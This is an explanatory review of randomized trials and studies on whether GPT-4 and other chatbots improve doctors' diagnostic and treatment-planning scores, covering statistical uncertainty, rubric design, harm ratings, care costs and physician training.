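Doctors with GPT-4 scored 0.9 points below GPT-4 alone after adjustment. Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported no significant difference and described the scores as comparable. Armitage summarized this in the release by writing that doctors with a chatbot "performed as well as the chatbot alone".

The estimate is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −9.0 to 7.2. Adding a doctor could have lowered GPT-4's score by 9 points or raised it by 7. Either effect would matter, because access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only about 6.5 points.

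A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it isn't precise enough to find one. A bathroom scale that is accurate only to within 5 kilograms can give the same reading for two people whose weights differ by 4.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish a "match". In the trial, GPT-4 alone did not differ significantly from the doctors with GPT-4 or from the doctors without it. Reading both results as matches would mean that GPT-4 matched both groups, even though the doctors with GPT-4 clearly outscored those without it.

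The interval is more than twice as wide as the one for the comparison between doctors. GPT-4 alone gave only 25 answers, and the researchers counted them in the statistical model as five attempts at each case by a single participant, because repeated answers from one LLM tend to resemble each other. They had also planned the size of the trial around the doctors. Using pilot data from three people, they calculated that they needed at least 84 doctors to have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups.

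#### An example with a 5-point margin

To show that two things perform equally well, researchers usually run an equivalence test. Before seeing any data, they choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin, they can rule out any larger difference.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues did not report a margin for this comparison, so I use 5 percentage points as an example. That is a little over one point on a 23-point case and somewhat less than the gain from having GPT-4. With that margin, the trial would show a match only if the whole interval lay between −5 and 5. The interval runs from −9.0 to 7.2, so the trial does not show equivalence. It does not show a difference either, because the interval includes zero.

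Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% interval. Here it would run from roughly −8 to 6 and would still fail. With the same estimate of −0.9, the 95% interval would need to be about half as wide to pass.

A wider margin would make the test easier to pass, so researchers have to choose it in advance and defend it on clinical grounds. With a margin of 11 points, doctors with GPT-4 would match GPT-4 alone, but doctors without GPT-4 would also match doctors with it, because the interval for that difference ends at 10.2. That margin is therefore too wide for anyone who thinks the trial showed a benefit from GPT-4.

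Loose wording of this kind is common in medical research. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, describes doctors who saw an LLM's standard advice as "comparable" to doctors who had no advice. The doctors with advice were 5.0 points more accurate, with an interval from −1.8 to 11.8, which includes a substantial benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review for surgeons, is more careful. It describes the diagnosis trial's interval as permitting "both some benefit and some disadvantage".

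In the treatment trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored close to GPT-4 alone, but the trial was too small to tell whether the doctors' involvement raised or lowered the score.

### Whether the chatbot alone beat doctors without it

GPT-4 alone scored 8.0 points above doctors with conventional resources, or 7.3 points after adjustment. (The raw gap between the two groups of doctors is also 7.3 points.) The adjusted gap has a confidence interval of −0.7 to 15.4 and a P value of 0.074. If GPT-4 were really no better than these doctors, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in 100.

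This falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper only describes GPT-4 alone as "trending toward scoring higher". Armitage left out this qualification and wrote that the chatbot "outperformed" doctors who had only the internet and medical references.

The claim may well be true. Most of the interval is above zero, and the estimated gap is slightly larger than the significant gap between the two groups of doctors. A P value of 0.074 is only slightly weaker evidence than 0.04, and it would be just as wrong to say that GPT-4 was no better than the doctors. The difficulty is again that there were only 25 GPT-4 answers.

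### Teams that beat people but not the machine

Jonathan Chen said in Stanford's 2025 release that the trial challenged his argument of many years that a human and a computer together would "do better than either one by itself". His reading fits the scores, since the doctors with GPT-4 did not outscore GPT-4 alone. Medical Economics drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, reporting "a synergistic effect between human expertise and AI assistance".

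Researchers who study human-AI teams use "augmentation" for a team that beats the human alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The treatment trial showed augmentation but not synergy. It can't rule out synergy, because the confidence interval for the difference between doctors with AI and AI alone extends to 7.2 points in favor of doctors with AI.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is the stronger partner. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can then improve simply by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why they need to be involved, legal and ethical reasons aside. The treatment trial's averages are equally consistent with doctors copying GPT-4's answers without adding anything and with doctors correcting some of its omissions while dropping some of its good points.

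#### The 2024 review

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all from before chatbots like GPT-4 were in common use. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so they could combine studies that score performance in different ways.

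On average, human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the human, but did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

One set of experiments in the review shows the pattern, using an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because a human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they reviewed.

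They also found that teams showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options, but did better when people produced something open-ended. The treatment trial is closer to the second kind, because doctors typed their plans in their own words. This could be one reason it showed no clear loss, though the average gain on open-ended tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

#### The same pattern with generative AI

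Results for newer systems follow the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI only, using AI agents to do nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. By 26 October 2026 they had results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI working alone, or 0.20 below when eight outlying experiments were excluded.

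Automation on this scale can introduce errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The experiments also differ so much in their tasks, people and AI systems that the average is a poor guide to any single use. Still, two reviews with different methods and almost entirely different studies found results in the same direction.

Their results can be compared with the treatment trial's, where one standard deviation is about 16 points. The 6.5-point gain from GPT-4 is about 0.4 standard deviations, a little below the average for generative AI. An average shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations would be about 6 points, which is well inside the trial's interval for the difference between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. The trial's result is therefore compatible with both no difference and the loss typical of such teams.

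#### Reviews of medical studies

Evidence from medicine alone is limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. They pooled two that had scored diagnosis or management on a combined scale and found that clinicians with an LLM scored 4.88 percentage points higher (confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12).

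A standard random-effects formula gives exactly these figures when applied to the diagnosis trial's 2 points and the treatment trial's 6.5. The pooled gain is therefore almost certainly the two Stanford-led trials combined, so it should not count as independent support for either. Wang and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall. It runs from −32 to 41 points, which shows that two trials are too few to predict the result of a third.

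Older medical AI could also help clinicians without making them better than the AI alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely reached "full complementarity", according to an abstract shared on a health forum by Fitton (2025), a retired family doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, was more positive, finding that most studies reported benefits for teams. But it also found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a benefit over unaided clinicians is much easier to show than a benefit over the AI.

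Some teams of a person and an AI do better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of students diagnosing rheumatic diseases, students with an LLM were more accurate than both the LLM alone and students without it. The researchers describe this as rarely demonstrated. The workflow trial is closer to the usual pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the trial's teams did better than doctors using conventional resources, without clearly surpassing the AI alone.

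In August 2026, an article in Medical Economics used the 2024 review to argue that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, involving a doctor tends to make outcomes worse. The review supports this on average for the experiments it covered, but those experiments measured performance on set tasks rather than patients' outcomes, and most used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that augmentation is a reasonable goal wherever law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every treatment plan needs to know whether GPT-4 improves that doctor's plans, and the trial provides fairly clear evidence on this for its five written cases.

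## Checking whether length, time or harm explains the gain

Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it, and they seem to have typed more. Either difference could raise their scores without any improvement in judgement. Doctors with GPT-4 could also have made more mistakes, which the rubric did not count.

### Length and time

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* also reports the gain adjusted for length and time. The researchers decided on these checks only after the trial.

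| What the estimate allows for | Gain with GPT-4, in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Differences between doctors and cases (the main result) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| The same, plus time spent | 5.4 (1.7 to 9.0) |
| The same, plus length of answer | 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7) |
| The same, plus length and time | 3.3 (0.4 to 6.1) |

Length explains more of the gain than time does. Answers scored about 0.3 points higher for every extra 100 characters, and adjusting for length cuts the gain by 2.8 points. These figures imply that doctors with GPT-4 typed roughly 900 more characters per case, or about 150 words.

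The rate of 0.3 percentage points per 100 characters is small compared with the differences between individual doctors' scores. In the trial's supplement, the doctor who scored 21 out of 23 on the atrial fibrillation case typed about 2,900 characters, and the doctor who scored 8 typed about 550. At the average rate, the extra text would add 7 percentage points, but the two scores are 57 points apart. The researchers chose these answers as examples of a high and a low score, so the gap is not typical. Still, most of it must come from the content of the answers rather than their length.

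Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 13.4 minutes per case, and those without it averaged 11.5. After adjustment the difference was 119 seconds, with a wide interval of 17 to 221. Each extra minute was associated with about 0.6 more points, so two minutes would correspond to a little over one point. Adjusting for time reduces the gain by roughly that amount. Both groups earned just over three points per minute, so GPT-4 made doctors' answers more complete but hardly more efficient to produce.

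### Why the adjusted figures are hard to interpret

Random assignment made the two groups of doctors similar, but it did not make answers of the same length comparable, because the doctors wrote them after some had received the chatbot. The 3.3-point figure is therefore not the true effect of GPT-4 with the padding removed.

Suppose a doctor working alone lists four considerations in 800 characters and earns four points. With GPT-4 she thinks of two more, so her answer grows to 1,200 characters and earns six points. The two extra points are a benefit of the chatbot, but an analysis that compares only answers of equal length would attribute much of that benefit to length. Statisticians call length a mediator here because the chatbot raises the score partly by making the answer longer.

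Comparing answers of equal length means comparing different kinds of doctors. A doctor who types 1,200 characters without GPT-4 is probably unusually thorough, while an average doctor might reach that length with it. This too would make the chatbot look less useful than it was.

The adjustment for length could also remove too little, because a character count is a crude measure of how many items a doctor listed. Eight blood tests in ward shorthand take up only about 40 characters. If doctors got more items from GPT-4 and abbreviated them, the adjusted gain of 3.7 points would still include some of the benefit of listing more.

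Goh, Gallo and colleagues conclude that length and time cannot account for the whole gain. That is reasonable, although the last interval in the table comes within half a point of zero. The relevant estimate is still 6.5 points for a hospital that wants to know whether access to GPT-4 raises scores on cases like these. The adjusted figures give some indication of how access raises them.

#### The missing control group

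GPT-4 may have helped by supplying ideas or simply by making doctors stop and think. Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that using it could have worked as a "time out". They noticed that doctors with GPT-4 more often expressed empathy for patients and colleagues in difficult situations.

To separate these explanations, they propose adding a group of doctors told to pause and consider other factors without an LLM. If that group scored as high as the doctors with GPT-4, a printed reminder might work as well as the chatbot. If it scored no higher than doctors with conventional resources, the benefit would have to come from something in the chatbot's answers.

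Researchers still leave out a group that revises without AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 written cases, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. The share of plans that followed medical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The study had no such group, and the researchers, most of whom work at Google, acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the extra review time. The treatment trial has less of this problem because it compared two groups that each had one hour.

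### The objection that the rubric rewards listing

Brodeur and colleagues' *Science* study reported that o1-preview scored 89% on the treatment trial's five cases. In reply, allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, published the text of an eLetter, a comment that *Science* posts online alongside a paper. Its main argument is about the rubric and can be set out in five steps:

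1. The rubric gives points for each creditable item in an answer.
2. It takes no points away for wrong or unnecessary items.
3. An extra item can therefore raise a score but cannot lower it.
4. LLMs write long, exhaustive answers, while doctors tend to write only what they would actually do.
5. An LLM can therefore outscore a doctor whose judgement is just as good or better.

The description of the rubric is largely accurate. The eLetter's example is another of the five cases, about a patient who is losing weight without trying. The first question offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient has enough to eat. A later question on antibiotics explicitly gives zero points for clinically wrong choices, but even there a doctor doesn't lose points already earned.

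A different scale in the *Science* study provides an extreme example. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four kinds of specialist. The graders gave the plan 1 out of 2, which meant "helpful".

Bergamaschi and colleagues support the claim that LLMs and doctors write differently. Doctors keep notes short, spread tests over several visits and limit those that are unlikely to help, whereas an LLM faces no penalty for listing every textbook test. They accept that models can therefore score higher on tests, including theirs, through "checklist-style completeness".

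The eLetter objects to comparisons between doctors and a chatbot working alone. The objection has less force against the treatment trial's main comparison, because doctors submitted the answers in both groups. It still has some force, because doctors with GPT-4 could copy items from lists GPT-4 produced.

#### How far the trial's safeguards answer it

Goh, Gallo and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They point out that each question had a maximum score and that a gain remained after adjusting for length and time.

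The limits on points somewhat reduce the advantage of a longer answer. On the atrial fibrillation case, 15 of the creditable items share nine points, so a doctor who lists all 15 scores no higher than one who lists the right nine. But a limit has an effect only once a doctor reaches it, and with average scores around 40%, most answers probably fell short of many of the limits. Another creditable item would still have earned points. A doctor who names ten factors is also more likely to include three creditable ones than a doctor who names three. The limits can hardly have mattered on the weight-loss question, which had 19 points for 22 items.

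Adjusting for length is a better answer, since doctors with GPT-4 still led by 3.7 points after the adjustment. But they may have listed many items in shorthand, which the adjustment wouldn't catch. A direct test would count the appropriate and inappropriate items in every answer and check whether GPT-4 increased both. That would require the answers as well as the public scores.

The objection therefore weakens claims about the chatbot alone more than the claim that GPT-4 helped doctors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* provides some outside evidence that reviewers can overrate a written plan. In clinics in Nigeria, academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred plans that health workers had revised with an LLM, while doctors who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

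### What the trial found about harm

Adam Rodman, one of the trial's graders, rated how likely each response was to cause harm and how serious that harm could be, without knowing which group the response came from. He rated individual responses, not whole cases, so the percentages below are not shares of patients.

| Rating | With GPT-4 | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Medium likelihood of harm | 8.5% | 11.4% |
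| High likelihood of harm | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Mild or moderate harm possible | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Severe harm or death possible | 7.7% | 7.5% |

Goh, Gallo and colleagues describe little to no difference in the harm ratings. But Mitchell wrote in the subheading of the Beth Israel Deaconess release that doctors using chatbots "made safer decisions", which the ratings do not support. Responses rated as having a medium likelihood of harm were less common with GPT-4, but those with a high likelihood were more common, and the figures for severe harm were almost identical.

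The harm ratings do not show that GPT-4 is harmless. One reviewer made all of them, so we can't tell how well two reviewers would have agreed. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and reports no confidence intervals for it, so the lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence of safety.

The harm ratings are weak evidence against the listing objection. If GPT-4 had led doctors to add many dangerous suggestions, the share of responses with potential for severe harm should have risen. But the objection is mostly about additions like unnecessary blood tests, which would barely affect these ratings.

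### NOHARM: a test that counts bad advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark, a standard test that scores harmful advice as well as good advice. Goh, Chen and Rodman are the paper's senior authors. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who gives advice without seeing the patient. The team rewrote the details to protect patients' identities.

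There are 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The team used LLMs to generate a wide range of possible actions, good and bad, and doctors narrowed them down to 4,249. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings at either end of the scale mark potential for severe harm, and the team counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed.

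#### Precision and recall

The benchmark's main score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of appropriate actions that an answer includes, which is close to what the treatment trial's rubric measures. Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, which the treatment trial left out. The combined score, called F1, is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

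Suppose a case has ten appropriate actions. One doctor recommends eight of them and nothing else, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. A second doctor recommends the same eight along with eight inappropriate actions. Recall is still 0.8, but precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.62. A purely additive rubric would give both doctors 80%. (This example treats all actions as equally important. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24.)

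An LLM does the grading. On a sample of 1,410 judgements, it agreed with doctors (kappa 0.80) slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another (0.78).

#### Most of the severe errors were omissions

Wu and colleagues report results for 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools that look up medical references before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

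This complicates the listing objection. If advice most often endangers patients by leaving something out, a rubric that rewards completeness measures something that matters. But the share of omissions may be too high, because the grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues also warn that these rates describe harm in their selected cases, not in real clinics.

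They checked whether longer answers had an advantage by penalizing those that ran longer than the experts' longest reference answer. The ranking of the models barely changed, which is reassuring for comparisons between models. But the check compared LLMs only with one another, so it doesn't show whether length helps a model against a doctor.

#### The gain appears again with 101 doctors

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 generalist attendings from across the United States. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 (a much newer OpenAI model), and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition.

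Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Because inappropriate advice lowers the score in this study, the result is the best available evidence that listing does not explain the whole benefit of an LLM. The doctors, cases and model all differed from those in the treatment trial, so the result cannot show how much of that trial's 6.5-point gain would remain under the same scoring.

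Many doctors made little use of the chatbot. Those who messaged GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a higher score. They also left out many of its appropriate suggestions and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Listing more would have helped in these cases, since the researchers calculated that doctors who added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans would have outscored both their actual answers and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

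The benchmark's precision score covers only recommendations that match an action on the experts' list, so an unnecessary test the experts didn't list doesn't lower the score. The raters also had instructions to consider harm to the patient and ignore expense.

### What the extra tests would cost

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote its own plan, which the researchers compared with the treating doctor's recorded plan. They priced the tests and referrals in both at 2026 rates for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

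Care plans from 20 general-purpose LLMs cost an average of $314 per visit, against $97 for the doctors' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The LLMs ranged from $209 to $599, and plans from systems built for medicine were no cheaper. About half of the difference between the AI and doctor averages came from tests, which accounted for $176 of the AI average and $71 of the doctors'. Specialist referrals contributed about as much to the difference.

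The excess came mainly from visits at which the doctor had ordered no tests, about two thirds of the total. TechTarget reports that the AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. Stanford Health Policy's statement that "every AI system recommended testing" in them could be misread as meaning that the systems always did so. Typical additions were a blood count, a cholesterol test and other routine screening. Instructions to keep costs down narrowed the gap but did not close it.

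Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the doctors had seen their patients and could rule things out in ways that a note does not record. They may also have ordered tests that they did not write down. Some of the extra care was worthwhile, since TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the doctor had omitted. The study did not follow patients, so we cannot tell from it how often an added test would have helped.

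These findings are compatible with NOHARM's, because a chatbot can recommend an unnecessary routine blood panel and still miss a referral the patient needs. The two studies also used different kinds of cases, since doctors write to specialists about problems that already call for more than routine care.

The cost study tested AI working alone, so the excess would reach patients in full only if doctors accepted every suggestion. Aran himself says that the systems "offer suggestions, not plans of care". Doctors in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study were selective, adding an inappropriate test or treatment in only 4% of cases after reading the AI's advice. But the grading followed medical guidance and ignored price, so a test could count as appropriate without being worth its cost at that visit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues did not price the plans in the treatment trial. Doing so would show whether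 doctors with GPT-4 scored higher partly because they ordered more care.

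## Why the same chatbot did not help doctors diagnose

GPT-4 did not clearly help doctors in the diagnosis trial, even though it far outscored them on its own. In the treatment trial, which used the same chatbot and recruited through the same three institutions, doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it.

### Six old cases and a 19-point scale

Goh and colleagues took their cases from a set of 105 used in a well-known 1994 evaluation of diagnostic computer programs. The cases describe real patients and have never been published, so GPT-4 should not have seen them in training. Four of the researchers each read at least 50 cases and together chose six, avoiding obvious diagnoses and extremely rare ones. They updated the laboratory results and replaced phrases that would give the answer away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash. The workflow trial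 later reused the six cases.

Doctors had an hour to work through as many cases as they could. For each case, they filled in a grid based on structured reflection, a method in which doctors weigh the evidence for and against each disease they are considering.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three candidate diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each candidate, up to 2 points each | 6 |
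| Findings that count against each candidate, up to 2 points each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Up to three next steps, such as tests | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** |

The score mostly measures how well doctors set out their evidence, and the final diagnosis counts for only about a tenth. A doctor who named three plausible diseases, picked the right one and proposed the ideal next steps, but wrote down no evidence, would score 7 out of 19, or 37%. A doctor who got everything right except the final diagnosis would score 89%.

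The median doctor scored about 14.5 points with GPT-4 and 14 without it. The confidence interval for the difference was −4 to 8 percentage points, which on this scale is a loss of less than one point to a gain of about one and a half. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

GPT-4 may have helped more with the final diagnosis than with the overall score. The odds of naming a diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high for doctors who had it. The interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0, so the result is consistent with no benefit and with a large one.

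The evidence on speed is just as uncertain. Stanford HAI reported that doctors with GPT-4 finished each case more than a minute faster on average, and quoted Ethan Goh saying that time savings alone could justify using such tools. The estimated saving was 82 seconds per case, but the confidence interval ranged from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

### The 18 answers behind "chatbots outperform doctors"

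GPT-4's median score of 92% comes from 18 answers, because the researchers wrote one prompt and ran it three times on each of the six cases. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. On the 19-point scale, the true lead could therefore be anywhere from less than half a point to nearly six points.

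The interval is this wide partly because the researchers treated all the runs as a single participant's work, as in the treatment trial. They wrote that GPT-4 did significantly better than both groups of doctors, but gave a difference and interval only for the comparison with the conventional-resources group.

Some news coverage also misreported the score as a rate of correct diagnoses. FOX 29's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors in diagnostic accuracy, study reveals* credited the chatbot with "90% accuracy in diagnosing the conditions". But GPT-4 could have earned much of its lead by filling in the grid more thoroughly. Jonathan Chen, one of the trial's senior authors, told Stanford HAI that doctors who feel they have found the diagnosis may not "waste time or space" explaining how they got there. That habit would lose them many points, since 12 of the 19 went to evidence for and against a diagnosis.

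GPT-4's lead was also unusual for chatbots of its time. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies of generative AI, which tested GPT-4 more than any other model. On average, the models were right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from non-expert doctors and 15.8 percentage points below experts. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and the average is weak evidence about newer models.

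### Good final answers, incomplete lists

A study from April 2026 appears to contradict GPT-4's high score. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models received each case in stages and answered questions along the way. Early on they had to list the diseases that could explain the findings (a differential diagnosis), and later give a final diagnosis.

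Every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis but less than 40% of those about final diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis*. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early instead of keeping several possibilities open, as doctors do.

The 80% failure rate depends heavily on strict marking. The questions came from the manual's "select all that apply" exercises, and a model failed a question if it missed any correct option or included any wrong one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time and fail the other 80%. The failure rate also doesn't show whether a list was too short or too long, and only short lists would fit the idea that models settle too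 early.

Even by a more lenient measure, the models were less accurate at listing possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) than at giving the final diagnosis. Using a statistical model, Rao and colleagues estimated the gap at about 21 percentage points, a much smaller weakness than the failure rates suggest.

Their summary score, PrIME-LLM, is lower than a model's average accuracy because it measures the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each kind of question. Area grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so a model that is right 80% of the time on all five kinds scores 64%. Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, gives a range of 64% to 78%, which corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 80% to 88%.

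These results are compatible with GPT-4's 92% in the diagnosis trial, because GPT-4 had to name only three plausible diseases there, each worth a point, and did not need a complete list. GPT-4 was also not among the 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested. They left reasoning settings off where they could, so newer models may do better in normal use.

Rao and colleagues did not test any doctors, so their study cannot show whether doctors write better lists. The *Science* study of OpenAI's o1 models compared them with doctors on 76 emergency cases. At triage, when least is known about a patient, the model found the correct diagnosis or came close in 67.1% of cases, while the doctors did so in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates. Its lead was largest at that stage. Models can be weakest early in a case and still outperform doctors, who also find that stage hard.

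### Three explanations the trial did not test

Researchers and reporters have suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Goh and colleagues tested none of these explanations in the diagnosis trial. They randomized access to the chatbot and let the doctors use it however they liked.

#### Poor prompts

Goh and colleagues point out that an LLM's answer depends on how a person words the request. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training in writing prompts. Sixteen of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had never used such chatbots or had used them less than once a month. Goforth (2024), in *Diagnosis*, quotes a New York Times report that only "a fraction of the doctors" realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a comprehensive answer.

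*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* found that doctors who pasted the whole case into the chatbot scored no higher than those who did not. It used chat logs from 95 cases in the diagnosis trial and 158 in the treatment trial. Pasting in the whole case was also one of the two most common approaches, so leaving out parts of the case does not seem to explain why the chatbot didn't help.

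This is inconclusive evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Doctors chose their own approach and may have pasted in the cases they found hardest, which would hide any benefit of pasting. The researchers classified only how much of the case a doctor entered. They had hoped to classify the instructions too, such as a request to argue against the leading diagnosis, but could not do so reliably from the logs. They also did not check how good GPT-4's replies were.

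Interviews with 22 doctors who tried GPT-4 on sample cases from the trials suggest why some did not give it the full case text. One assumed that the full text would "overwhelm" the chatbot. Another summarized each case because pasting it in felt like handing over the thinking. A third found that GPT-4 picked up details that such a summary left out.

#### Holding on to a first impression

The Times report that Goforth quotes describes doctors as "wedded to their own idea of the correct diagnosis". One of the 22 interviewed doctors described deliberately asking GPT-4 only whether the data supported an existing idea, and not wanting "a computer [to] give me a diagnosis initially". A doctor who does this may never learn that another disease fits better, even if GPT-4 answers every question helpfully.

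One interview does not show how common this was. Doctors also miss diagnoses for reasons other than stubbornness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites research in which gaps in knowledge contributed to missed diagnoses about as much as biased thinking did. A chatbot ought to be good at filling such gaps, so a full explanation must also cover why it didn't.

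#### Dismissing correct suggestions

Stanford HAI reported that many doctors given GPT-4 "did not agree with or factor in" its diagnosis, but it inferred this from the gap between their scores and GPT-4's. The gap could also have come from doctors who agreed with GPT-4 about the disease but scored lower because they typed a shorter list of findings.

Researchers could help settle this by going through the chat logs case by case, noting each correct suggestion GPT-4 made, and checking whether the doctor's answer included it. The typology study did not do this. The later NOHARM study found that doctors writing treatment plans with GPT-5.4 left out many of its appropriate suggestions, so the explanation is plausible for diagnosis too.

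### Doctors in Pakistan who had training

People often take a trial in Pakistan to show that training solves the problem. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors took a course on using LLMs, then completed up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Graders marked their candidate diagnoses, evidence and next steps. The trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that the course lasts at least ten hours and covers how to write prompts and judge the answers.

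Doctors with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, with an interval of 22.8 to 32.2. That is more than ten times the estimate in the diagnosis trial, and chance cannot plausibly explain it. The researchers concluded that doctors critically need AI education. LUMS, a university in Lahore, says their work has since appeared in *Nature Health*.

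The trial cannot show that the training made the difference, because both groups had it and only access to GPT-4o was randomized. It shows that trained doctors did much better with the chatbot than without it. Untrained doctors in the same hospitals might have gained just as much from using it.

The doctors in Pakistan also had more room to improve. Without an LLM they averaged 42.6%, while the median doctor in the American trial scored 74% on a similar scale. They also used a newer model and had 15 more minutes. Any of these differences could have contributed to the larger gain.

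To find out whether training helps doctors use a chatbot, researchers would need four groups of doctors: one with training and a chatbot, one with only training, one with only a chatbot, and one with neither. If training helps, the chatbot should raise scores more among the trained doctors than among the untrained ones.

Even with training, doctors who used GPT-4o scored 11.5 percentage points lower than GPT-4o alone (interval 5.5 to 17.5). Following the model more closely would have raised their scores on average, but it could also lead doctors to accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined that risk in a separate trial.

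### Why treatment decisions came out differently

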